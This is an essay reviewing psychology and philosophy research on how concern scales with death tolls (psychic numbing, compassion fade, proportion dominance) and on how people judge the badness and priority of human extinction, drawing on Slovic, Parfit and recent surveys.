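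Disasters that coincided with other big news were less likely to receive relief. According to a paper quoted in the Mungowitz End blog post *not surprising and yet* (2007), a disaster on the most crowded news days needed six times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief as one on the quietest days. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many as one on an ordinary day. Location had an even larger effect on coverage. An African disaster needed forty times as many deaths as a similar one in Eastern Europe to get the same expected coverage.

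Eisensee and Strömberg argue that news coverage is the only plausible explanation. However, a crisis big enough to fill the news might also keep officials too busy to respond to a foreign flood, even if newspapers had covered it. The Olympics are the best answer to this objection, because they fill the news without giving relief officials much extra work. Still, the sums were small for a national budget, and a decision to send tents and food may be more sensitive to headlines than a decision to regulate an industry.

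### When a disaster changes policy

The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997) and *Lessons of Disaster* (2006). He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that greater harm may come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn about the event at almost the same time.

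When everyone learns of a problem at the same time, officials and established interests cannot decide beforehand how to describe it or whether to mention it. Groups that want change also gain an example that is hard to ignore. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 could have led to a nuclear war, but it stayed secret for years, so it could not start a debate about nuclear risk at the time.

In Birkland's account, attention to the event comes first. Groups then mobilize around it, debate follows about what caused it and what would prevent another, and a new law may pass. The process can stop at any of these points.

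The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had argued over oil spill bills for more than a decade, so proposals were ready, and environmental groups were already pressing for them. The spill led to the Oil Pollution Act, which became law in August 1990.

A disaster can have little effect on prevention when no organized group is promoting it. Birkland compared earthquakes with hurricanes. Seismologists and engineers had spent years promoting measures against earthquake damage, and they could use each new earthquake to argue for them. Measures against hurricane damage had no comparable group of advocates for much of the period he studied, and Congress mostly debated relief after a hurricane.

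Elected officials have an electoral incentive to fund disaster relief rather than preparedness. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending with election returns in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021). They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, even though each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. A focusing event may therefore lead to a lot of spending but very little protection against the next disaster.

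Events also have less influence when opposing sides disagree about what happened. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released little radiation. Opponents of nuclear power saw a near-disaster, while supporters could say that the containment building had worked. Regulators tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning, but the accident didn't settle the argument over nuclear power.

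Birkland's conditions are easier to apply in hindsight, since it's often clear that a proposal was ready only once it has passed. They still help explain why similar alarms have different results. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, many people suspected a bomb, and a commission under Vice President Al Gore recommended tighter aviation security. Investigators later blamed a fuel tank, the urgency faded, and airlines and regulators had put only some of the recommendations into practice by September 2001. About ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September, Congress made airport screening a federal responsibility.

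## Psychic numbing as the number of deaths grows

Hiroshima survivors told Robert Jay Lifton in interviews that they very quickly "ceased to feel", as Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) recount in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. This psychic numbing was useful, because a person surrounded by thousands of dying neighbours could not have grieved for each of them and still looked for water. Rescue workers needed the same protection to keep working.

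Slovic extended the term to distant observers to explain failures such as the world's response to Rwanda. The 1994 genocide there killed about 800,000 people in 100 days, and early on the UN Security Council cut its peacekeeping force from 2,500 to 270. The force's commander believed that 5,500 reinforcements could have saved tens of thousands of people. Slovic accepts that every genocide has its own political obstacles, but he thinks a failure that keeps happening needs a more general explanation. He proposes numbing, which in distant observers doesn't help anyone cope and, he says, leads to apathy.

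Part of the failure to respond may have a simpler explanation, which is a lack of news coverage. By Slovic's own figures, the nightly newscasts of the three big American networks gave the genocide in Darfur, Sudan, a total of 26 minutes in 2004. The death toll can hardly have numbed viewers who had barely heard of the genocide.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues used "psychic numbing" for the emotional shutdown Lifton described and "psychophysical numbing" for a more perceptual problem, in which each additional life counts for less as the number at stake grows. Later writers often use "psychic numbing" for both, but a person can value the thousandth life less than the first without having shut down any feeling.

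### Four curves

Slovic drew four curves showing how the value of saving lives changes with the number saved. Two show how people arguably should value lives, and the other two show how they seem to value them.

If every life has equal value, then v(N) = N, and saving 200 people is worth twice as much as saving 100.

Very large losses are arguably worse than the sum of the deaths, because they threaten the survival of a whole community. A simple way to write this is v(N) = N + T, where T is a large extra amount added only when the loss is too big for the group to recover. Human extinction is the extreme case. Slovic represents the same idea with a curve that bends upwards gradually instead of jumping.

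In psychophysical numbing, each additional death adds less to people's concern as the number of deaths grows. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner found that people notice a change in a stimulus only if it is a large enough share of the original. A candle lights up a dark room but makes no visible difference in sunshine. The psychologist S. S. Stevens later showed that the strength of many sensations fits a power function, in which the physical intensity is raised to some exponent, usually below 1. In some studies of brightness the exponent is 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright.

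With an exponent of 0.5, the value of saving N lives is v(N) = N^0.5. Saving the first 100 people adds 10 units of value. Saving another 100 after the first 10,000 raises the total from 100 to about 100.5, which adds only about 0.5 units, a twentieth as much.

Slovic's last curve shows what he calls the collapse of compassion. Feeling is greatest for one person, begins to fall at two, and at some larger number the victims become merely a statistic. This decline is usually called compassion fade. Scope insensitivity, in which people respond about equally whatever the number of victims, lies between slower growth and decline, but Slovic did not draw it. The table compares these patterns, using an exponent for decline that is invented for illustration.

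| Lives | Equal value, N | Slower growth, N^0.5 | No growth | Decline, N^−0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.25 |

People often apply the slogan "the more who die, the less we care" to all these patterns, but it fits only a decline in concern. If concern grows, but more slowly than the number of deaths, a war that kills a billion people still seems about 32 times as bad as one that kills a million. That ratio is far too low, but people would still most want to prevent the larger war.

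The patterns also differ in whether a higher death toll would help raise an alarm. In 2005, estimates of the deaths in Darfur ranged from 60,000 to 400,000, and those counting hoped that the total would shock the world. If value grows as N^0.5, the higher estimate would have seemed about 2.6 times as bad as the lower one, so the counting was worthwhile. If people don't respond to scale, the higher estimate made no difference. If compassion declines as deaths increase, it would have made the public care less.

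Slovic quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said of a nuclear war, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." The remark describes the problem fairly, but it is compatible with concern growing more slowly, levelling off or declining as the number of deaths rises.

### The same lives in a smaller camp

The best direct estimate of the exponent comes from an experiment by Summers and others, described by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues. People judged the size of past wars from their death tolls, and their answers fitted an exponent of 0.32. At that exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues give the figure as three times, but that would need an exponent of 0.5. When people saw the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which means each death counted almost equally. If the numbing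 came entirely from a law of perception, dividing the tolls by the number of days shouldn't remove it, so at least part of it depends on how the tolls are presented.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, 54 students imagined they were officials of a small developing country and chose between pairs of programmes. One programme improved roads and another created jobs. Two others supplied clean water that would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, either in a camp of 11,000 or in one of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with the road and job programmes, but never saw the two water programmes together. On a scale from −6 to 6, their average preference was 0.45 for the water programme in the small camp and −0.20 for the one in the large camp.

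Most of the students knew that both programmes saved the same number of people. When asked directly, 44% still said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14% chose the larger one and 42% had no preference. Choosing the smaller camp could be sensible, since scarce water might start a riot in a huge camp or disease might spread faster there. But only one student mentioned riots and seven mentioned contagion, and several of those seven cited it as a reason to choose the larger camp.

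The second experiment asked 162 students to rate, from 0 to 8, the benefit of sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive. The average rating was 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. Students would send the plane to a small camp 93% of the time and to a large camp 59% of the time. The plane's reliability mattered much less. A plane with a 60% chance of working would save 900 people on average instead of 1,500, yet students rated it only a third of a point below a plane that was certain to work.

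In the third study, 165 students decided how many lives a new treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. About two-thirds set a higher number when the disease was more common. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000, so they apparently valued a life saved from the more common disease less than a tenth as much. Another 28% gave the same number however many people the disease killed, and their median was only 100.

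These experiments are hard to interpret because they varied how many people were at risk, rather than how many a programme would save. The curve N^0.5 predicts the preference for the small camp. If everyone in the camp would otherwise die, saving 4,500 of 11,000 people is worth about 24 units and saving 4,500 of 250,000 is worth about 4.5. But someone who prefers to save a higher percentage would make the same choice, even if they didn't value lives according to the curve, since the first programme saves 41% of the camp and the second less than 2%.

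Slovic reports an experiment on airport safety in which students supported a measure that would save 98% of 150 lives at risk more strongly than a measure that would save 150 lives. They also gave more support to saving 95%, 90% or 85% of the 150, although 85% is only about 128 people. A curve that rises with the number of lives saved could not produce this result, but proportion dominance, a preference for saving a high percentage of those at risk, could. Proportion dominance need not reduce support for measures against very large dangers, because a measure that would save everyone at risk saves 100% however many people that is.

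Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They ran the plane experiment twice and found the original pattern both times. Camp size explained 62% and 24% of the variation in ratings (partial eta squared), compared with 55% in the original. These are very large effects for this literature.

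Ziano and colleagues ran the experiment with the paired programmes three times. Each time, people preferred to help the larger camp, the opposite of the original result. The reversal was about as strong as the original effect, explaining 6%, 21% and 13% of the variation compared with 14%. They call this "psychophysical sensitization". FORRT records the outcome as mixed.

It is unclear why one format produces numbing and the other its opposite. With the planes, every page stated what share of the camp's need the plane would meet, such as a rise from 5% to 50% in a small camp and from 5% to 7% in a large one, and those percentages are hard to ignore. With the pairs, people weighed refugees against jobs or roads at home, and a camp of 250,000 may have seemed the bigger emergency. Ziano and colleagues list the comparison procedure and the priority people give to their own country among the possible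 causes. A preference that changes direction with the questionnaire is not good evidence that people value lives along a fixed curve.

### One child, two children, eight children

The evidence for an actual decline comes mostly from donations. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues showed Swedish students the appeal about Rokia, the girl from Mali, a matching appeal about a boy called Moussa, or both. In the first study, 208 students made hypothetical donations, which averaged 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for both. In the second, 168 students could donate from 70 kronor they had just earned, and gave an average of 24.5 for one child and 21.5 for both.

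That second difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a difference in the unexpected direction. The usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about .10.

In a third study, researchers asked 107 students to give real money to one, two or eight children, while electrodes recorded activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling. Average gifts fell from 24.9 kronor for one child to 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. Activity in the smiling muscle also fell, mostly between one child and two. Västfjäll and colleagues interpret this activity as a sign of good feeling, either warmth towards the child or the pleasure of helping. Activity in a frowning muscle, a sign of bad feeling, did not change significantly.

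Gifts do fall, but only by 14% between one child and eight. If they kept falling at the same rate, which nobody has tested, a million children would attract about 9 kronor. Giving less as the number of children grew would be absurd, but it would not mean that people had stopped caring.

In a study of another 131 students, Västfjäll and colleagues also removed the decline by telling some participants that the children belonged to one family and showing the children in a single photograph. Gifts in this study were hypothetical.

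| Appeal | Average gift (kronor) | Good feeling (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One child | 31.8 | 3.4 |
| Two unrelated children | 25.9 | 3.0 |
| Eight unrelated children | 20.0 | 2.6 |
| A family of two children | 32.9 | 3.1 |
| A family of eight children | 32.1 | 3.3 |

People responded as strongly to a family of eight as to one child, but no more strongly, so presenting the group as a unit replaced the decline with scope insensitivity. Each row is based on only about 26 students, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

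The last study in the paper was about deaths rather than rescues. In its scenario, a train carrying a toxic chemical had derailed, and 559 American students chose between two plans. One would result in either 40 or 60 deaths, with equal chances. The other would result in either 150 deaths or none, and about half of the students chose it. In other versions, the better outcome of this second plan was the death of one named engineer instead of no deaths, and only 34% chose it. The share was 33% with two named engineers and 40% with three.

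Västfjäll and colleagues interpret the first drop as a special aversion to losing one identified person. But many students said they liked the chance of no deaths, and a single death removes that chance whether or not the victim is identified. The rise from 33% to 40%, which would indicate fading compassion, was not statistically significant.

The broadest support for compassion fade comes from *Helping one or helping many* (2019), in which Butts and colleagues combined 95 samples totaling 13,259 people. They report that people intended to give less help to larger groups of victims, and also gave less. However, the samples averaged about 140 people, and publication bias distorts collections of small studies the most. When Maier and colleagues corrected for this bias in the related research on identifiable victims, almost no effect remained.

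Donations after real disasters don't obviously fit the curve either. Private donors gave more than $1 billion after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and more than $4 billion after Hurricane Katrina. Västfjäll and colleagues reasonably reply that these were sudden events with a clear end and weeks of vivid coverage, unlike chronic hunger, and that $4 billion was small compared with the more than $250 billion in damage from Katrina. They also concede that mass suffering can move people a great deal, and that how people learn of it may matter more than the number of dead.

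### How people write about the dead

Appeals used in laboratory studies show at most eight children or give only a statistic. Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues covered the whole range of death tolls in *The More Who Die, the Less We Care* by measuring how people write about deaths. They collected 16,152 articles from the *New York Times*, 80,912 from other online news sources and 21,214 Reddit comments, all of which gave a number of deaths. A program then averaged the ratings of the words in each text, using a list in which Americans had scored nearly 14,000 words from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant).

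In both sets of news articles, the wording was most negative when between 10 and 99 people had died. Articles about 1,000 or more deaths were less negative than those about fewer than ten. Words of fear and anger were also rarer at the highest tolls, in both the news and the comments. But the overall pleasantness of the comments showed no such pattern, and in two of the three collections, words of disgust became more common as the toll rose.

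The main difficulty is that the effect is small. After Bhatia and colleagues allowed for the cause of death, going from 10 deaths to a million made the wording more pleasant by about 0.04 points on the nine-point scale in the *New York Times* and 0.05 in the other news. With so many articles, even that difference is highly statistically significant, but a reader would be very unlikely to notice it.

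Wording is also an indirect measure of caring. A reporter at the scene of a shooting writes about blood and screaming, while an article that mentions a thousand deaths may be about a trade dispute with a country that once had a famine. Bhatia and colleagues controlled for whether a text contained words such as war, murder or famine, but this can't remove every such difference, and they warn that the emotion in a text doesn't perfectly reflect what people feel.

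Numbing might also develop over time, as people get used to a rising toll. Vargas, Maier and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping*, counted negative words in English Twitter posts about the pandemic. The share of such words began to fall after November 2020, just as American deaths climbed to more than 4,000 a day. They call this a paradox and suggest psychophysical numbing as one cause. But vaccination began in the same weeks, and they conclude that it played a key role. People who expect an epidemic to end have a good reason to sound less afraid, even when deaths are at their highest.

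### Why feeling might not keep pace

Slovic attributes psychic numbing to the limited capacity of attention and feeling. People see an individual as a coherent unit and form a clear impression of them, but they process a group more superficially. Västfjäll and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less sympathy for a child who needed help when other children were in view. The result with the families also fits this explanation, because a family is a unit.

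Earlier research found that people sympathize more with "people in a group" than with "a group of people", because the first wording draws attention to individuals. Garinther (2021), in *Framing Effects in Persuasive Messaging*, reproduced this effect with descriptions of accountants, then tested the wording in appeals for refugees. The appeal that stressed individuals raised no more money than the one that stressed the group or the one for a single refugee.

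Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, argue that people can feel for a crowd but choose not to. In their account, people expect the needs of a large group to be overwhelming, so they suppress their emotions in advance. Compassion collapsed only among people who expected a request for money in one experiment, people who were good at controlling their emotions in another, and people told to hold back their feelings in a third. This account is closer to Lifton's than Slovic's is, since feeling shuts down because it would be too much to bear. But the survivors Lifton described had no way to leave, whereas a distant observer can also suppress feeling to avoid giving money.

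The two accounts suggest different remedies. If people are unable to feel compassion for many victims, the only option is to present the group as a single unit. If they are suppressing their compassion, then removing the burden of caring, or encouraging them to accept the feeling, should restore compassion at any scale. Västfjäll and colleagues object that negative feelings did not predict donations in their data, while the loss of positive feelings did. They argue that people who had suppressed their distress should have shown a different pattern. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because people could also avoid the warmth that makes a request hard to refuse.

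A third possible explanation is a sense of futility. One gift can change one child's life, but it does little to reduce the need of three million. In the meta-analysis, Butts and colleagues found that when groups were larger, people expected to have less impact and to feel less good about helping, and that both helped to explain the drop in help. Concern for the victims did not fall significantly. If that is right, "the less we care" is the wrong description, since people cared about as much but thought helping would do less good.

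The evidence for futility as an explanation is also incomplete. Students in Västfjäll and colleagues' first study thought a gift was slightly less likely to make a difference to two children than to one, but this didn't explain why they gave less. In the studies that Hornsey and colleagues pooled, telling people that their gift would achieve more hardly changed how much they gave.

Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed in 2009 that the curve comes from memory rather than feeling. They suggested that people have no fixed scale for death tolls, so a new toll seems bad if it ranks high among the ones they remember. Small tolls are far more common than large ones, so a toll's rank rises quickly at first as the number of deaths grows, then more slowly.

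People may judge a death toll by its rank among the tolls they remember. Suppose someone remembers twenty tolls, and a disaster that kills 10 people ranks above eleven of them, one that kills 100 above sixteen, and one that kills 1,000 above eighteen (the numbers are invented). Going from 10 deaths to 100 then raises the rank by five, but going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only two. Olivola and Sagara supported this idea by changing the tolls that people saw before a choice, which changed the risks they took with lives. They also found that people were less willing to gamble with lives in countries where disasters with many deaths are more frequent.

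In a simple version of this account, any toll above the worst one a person remembers ranks first, so 200,000 deaths and 200 million would seem equally bad to someone who remembers no toll that high. This would make people insensitive to scope at the top of the scale, but it can't make their concern decline as the toll grows. It would also mean that numbing is partly a result of good luck, because people who have seen few great disasters have few large tolls to compare a new one with.

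### Judging options side by side

In most of these studies, each person sees only one appeal, a design psychologists call separate evaluation. Much of the numbing goes away in joint evaluation, where the same person sees the options together.

Kogut and Ritov, who had found larger gifts for one sick child than for eight, also asked people to choose between giving to one of the eight and giving to the other seven. Slovic reports that 69% chose the seven. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also found that people favored the larger number when they compared options directly. The students in their study who had required treatments for more common diseases to save more lives then ranked three treatments that would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, 15,000 of 160,000 and 20,000 of 290,000. Most ranked them by the number saved, and only about 16% by the proportion.

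Joint evaluation doesn't always have this effect. Jenni and Loewenstein's participants still preferred the road programme that saved everyone at risk when they saw the two side by side. But both programmes saved the same number of people, so choosing the higher proportion didn't mean more deaths. Many people seem to use proportion to choose between programmes that save equal numbers, but disregard it when using it would mean letting more people die.

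This suggests that people believe more lives matter more, but fail to apply that principle when nothing prompts them to compare. News presents disasters one at a time, so people evaluate them separately. A budget, at least in principle, puts the options side by side.

### Insensitivity or decline

Several of the larger recent studies did not find that people's responses rose or fell with the number of victims. These include experiments by Majumder and colleagues and by Hart and colleagues, and Garinther's refugee appeals. Västfjäll and colleagues cite an older example in which people who saw photographs gave about as much to save one panda as to save four. In *Scope insensitivity*, Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2014) use that term for the problem in public policy and relate it to the limits of intuition.

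The opposing evidence comes from the small Swedish studies, a meta-analysis of mostly small samples, and differences in wording too slight to notice. Responses to charity appeals that people see one at a time therefore probably stay flat as the number of victims grows, though they may decline somewhat for unrelated victims in a face-to-face setting. For whole catastrophes, people's judgments of past wars suggest that responses grow slowly with the death toll, though they grew nearly in proportion when tolls were given as deaths per day.

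## How people judge human extinction

Human extinction today would kill everyone, about eight billion people. If concern grows only slowly with the number of deaths, as people's judgments of past wars suggest, losing everyone should seem hardly worse than losing nearly everyone. But extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born, and the death toll doesn't include them.

### Parfit's three outcomes

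The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Peace is clearly the best outcome and the death of everyone the worst. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and 99% or the one between 99% and 100%. He expected most people to choose the first, and he thought they were badly wrong.

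If only deaths count, most people are right to see a bigger difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and extinction. With eight billion people alive, the war would kill 7.92 billion, 99 times as many as the remaining 80 million who would also die in an extinction.

Parfit reached the opposite answer by counting what extinction would prevent. Civilization began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion. Survivors of the 99% war could in time rebuild, and their descendants could live through the rest of that time. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 lives still to come. If preventing one of those lives were as bad as a death, the step from 99% to 100% would be more than a million times as large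 as the step from peace to 99%.

Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would regret the loss of future happiness. Other people care little about that total but a lot about science, art and moral progress, where the greatest achievements probably lie ahead.

### A different way of thinking

Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that extinction changes how people think, as well as how much they feel. He thought people moved to a "separate magisterium", a domain with its own rules, when considering far more deaths than the tens of millions caused by the worst catastrophes in written history, and especially when considering the death of everyone. Someone who would never hurt a child says that "maybe the human species doesn't really deserve to survive". People who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris discuss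 human extinction calmly, even though everyone in Paris would die too.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. "The end of the world" is a phrase from prophecy, novels and films, so people respond to it as they would to a story. He admitted that this was only his own observation, and that there were not yet any experiments on the psychology of existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential).

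Later surveys suggest he was describing a minority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked two American samples and one Chinese sample about humanity going extinct within 100 years. Between 66% and 70% called it bad, 7% to 9% good, and the rest neither. The minority may be serious. Some scholars think extinction would reduce the suffering and moral evil that humans cause, a view that Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) discuss and reject in *Human Extinction and AI*.

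Thinking of extinction in mythical terms doesn't necessarily make people passive. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed Christians, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, and found that their beliefs about the end of the world helped predict how far they would support extreme action against global risks.

### Testing Parfit's prediction

Schubert and colleagues seem to have been the first to test Parfit's guess about most people, 35 years after he made it. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and didn't specify the kind of catastrophe. They also lowered the near-extinction toll from 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible.

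Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who put no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Each participant was randomly given one of five versions. The basic version had only the three outcomes. In two others, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, or made people sterile instead of killing them. Another reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and told them that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and go on to a long future. The last said that extinction would prevent a very long future without war, crime or depression.

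The table gives the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater, and so judged extinction uniquely bad. The last column is for 71 people, recruited mostly through effective altruism groups, who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
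| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | | |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people. Among the British and American public, every increase over the basic version was significant except the one for sterilization in the United States, which narrowly missed significance. The result from the people focused on existential risk is less informative than it looks, because many of them had probably read Parfit's argument before, and this may have shaped their answers.

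Schubert and colleagues asked the second question only of people who had given the expected ranking, and fewer people gave that ranking after the long-term reminder. Among everyone who read each version, the British shares were 19% without the reminder and 39% with it, so the reminder still roughly doubled the share.

The rankings also give Yudkowsky's suggestion a little support. In Britain, 90% of participants gave the expected ranking for zebras, but only 83% did for people. A few participants may have thought that human extinction, unlike zebra extinction, would not be very bad.

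### Numbing or a missing future

Either numbing or valuing every life equally could explain the answers to the basic version. With numbing at an exponent of 0.5, losing 80% of a population seems about 89% as bad as losing all of it (the square root of 0.8 is 0.89), so the last fifth adds only about 11%. Someone who valued every life equally would also choose the step from no catastrophe to 80%, because it involves four times as many deaths as the step from 80% to 100%.

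The other versions are better tests of the numbing explanation. The 89% doesn't depend on population size, so the curve predicts the same answer for zebras as for people. Yet nearly twice as many participants thought extinction uniquely bad for zebras as for people. The long-term reminder doubled the share who thought extinction uniquely bad in both countries, without changing any death toll. Numbing can't explain either result without some further assumption.

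Schubert and colleagues think people neglect the long-term consequences of extinction because they feel strongly for the victims and concentrate on their suffering. This is close to the opposite of numbing, since it attributes the neglect to too much feeling. However, they infer the feeling from the pattern of answers, and the weak sterilization result in the United States is a problem for their explanation, because sterilization kills nobody.

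The lack of a mental image of the lost future may also be part of the explanation. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people said how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. On average, they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Daniel Kahneman and others suggested that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and that their feeling about that image largely determines their offer. People probably picture much the same corpses and empty cities whether a catastrophe kills 80% of humanity or everyone. They have no image of the centuries that would be lost unless someone supplies one, as the text about a very good future did.

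The prompts do not test this idea cleanly. The long-term reminder made the expected answer nearly explicit. The text about a very good future said that humanity would recover from the 80% catastrophe, described the future as both long and happy, and added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Any of these could have raised the figure. The statement about recovery may matter a lot, because someone who doubts that civilization would survive the loss of 80% of humanity has little reason to think that losing the last 20% would be uniquely bad.

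After the long-term reminder, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still thought the step to 80% was greater. Forgetting about the future can't fully explain this judgment, so some people probably remember it and give it less weight than Parfit did.

### Can future people be victims?

An extinction event would make everyone alive an identified victim, at least in the sense that it is already determined who will die. If a catastrophe will kill 80% of people, nobody knows in advance who they are, but if it will kill 100%, the participants in these experiments know that they and their children will be among the dead. A strong effect of determination should have made the step from 80% to 100% seem especially bad. The answers to the basic version don't suggest that it did, which fits the failed replications of the identifiable victim effect.

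People who have not yet been born can be statistical victims. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a lazy technician who doesn't check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later it leaks, killing and injuring thousands. The same people would presumably have been born whether or not the technician checked the tank, so the leak harms them in the ordinary way, even though nobody could have named them when the technician skipped the check.

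Extinction would prevent later generations from ever existing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that people now alive affect whether future people will exist, how many there will be and who they will be. The European Union's Erasmus student exchanges, for example, may have led to more than a million births, most of which would probably not have happened otherwise.

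Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, distinguishes people whose identity is unknown from people whose identity is not settled by any fact. After a mass vaccination, there may be no fact about which people would have died without it, and only such people are statistical in his strict sense. Unlike the vaccinated, the people whom extinction would prevent from being born never exist, so they are not even statistical victims if a victim has to be someone who is harmed.

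Żuradzki knows of no psychological study that tests whether people respond differently to these kinds of unidentified people. Grodeck, in *Cooperating With Future Generations*, describes a related experiment in which people were less generous when their choice affected who would come to exist.

### Moral views behind the common answer

Some philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which an act can be wrong only if it harms someone who does or will exist. On this view, extinction is terrible because it harms the people who die, while people who are never born lose nothing. Most of Schubert and colleagues' participants would then be right that the step from 80% of people dying to 100% is smaller than the step from no deaths to 80%.

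Parfit (2017) rejects principles of this kind because they imply that if everyone chose to have no children, and so ended human history, nobody would have done anything wrong. He calls the principles "deeply mistaken" but concedes that this isn't obvious, since it is natural to doubt that something can be bad if it is bad for no one. His own view is impersonal, meaning that he compares how good outcomes are without asking who is better or worse off. Johnson (2003), in *Future Generations and Contemporary Ethics*, similarly argues that an ethic concerned only with individuals can't explain why future generations matter.

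The public seems undecided about whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans, the average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. The same people expected the future to be roughly as good as the present, and the better they thought it would be, the worse they thought extinction would be (r = .51). Someone who accepts Parfit's way of counting could therefore still think extinction less bad if they are pessimistic about the future.

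Most people don't hold a purely person-affecting view either. When Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, two of the three that respondents endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress and the failure to protect future generations. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, found that people preferred a humanity of one million at a time that lasted 300,000 years to a larger one that died out sooner, which suggests that they value the continuation of humanity for its own sake. Many people who hold this value apparently don't apply it to Parfit's comparison until something reminds them of it, much as people who care about numbers often ignore them when they see one charity appeal at a time.

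### Extinction among other priorities

People's views of how bad extinction would be don't determine how much they want done about it. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In a 2023 poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026), 70% of American voters called extinction risk from AI a global priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transportation and car crashes.

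Extinction ranked sixth overall, but people disagreed about it more than about any other issue. The standard deviation of its ranks was 2.73, compared with the 2.29 that random ranking would produce, so many people must have put extinction near the top of the list and many others near the bottom.

A belief that extinction is almost impossible doesn't explain its low average ranking. The median American put the chance within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. In a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk, the median estimate was 6%. These figures count against Yudkowsky's suggestion that people underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened, although such estimates depend heavily on the wording of the question.

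Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Among the 185 Americans, 71% set this threshold above their own estimate of the risk. Since 63% of them had agreed that extinction should already be the top priority, at least a third contradicted themselves.

Two experiments tried to change people's priorities. In the first, half of 1,000 Americans said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to deserve top priority, then answered the same question about human extinction. The world has about 8,000 times as many people, so someone who multiplies probability by deaths and answers 20% for the city should answer 0.0025% for the world. The city question lowered the median threshold for extinction, but only from 20% to 9.5%, and did not significantly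 change how people would divide resources between extinction and other issues.

In the other experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an outcome's probability by its value, and were then told to reason that way. Their priorities stayed the same, and their median estimate of the risk fell from 12% to 5%.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed, but their data give some reason to doubt this. On the same scale from −3 to 3, the untrained group in the second experiment leaned towards current issues (−0.7), while the comparison group in the first leaned towards preventing extinction (0.5). The comparison group had just read about a risk that would kill everyone if it happened, and that short text may have shifted their priorities.

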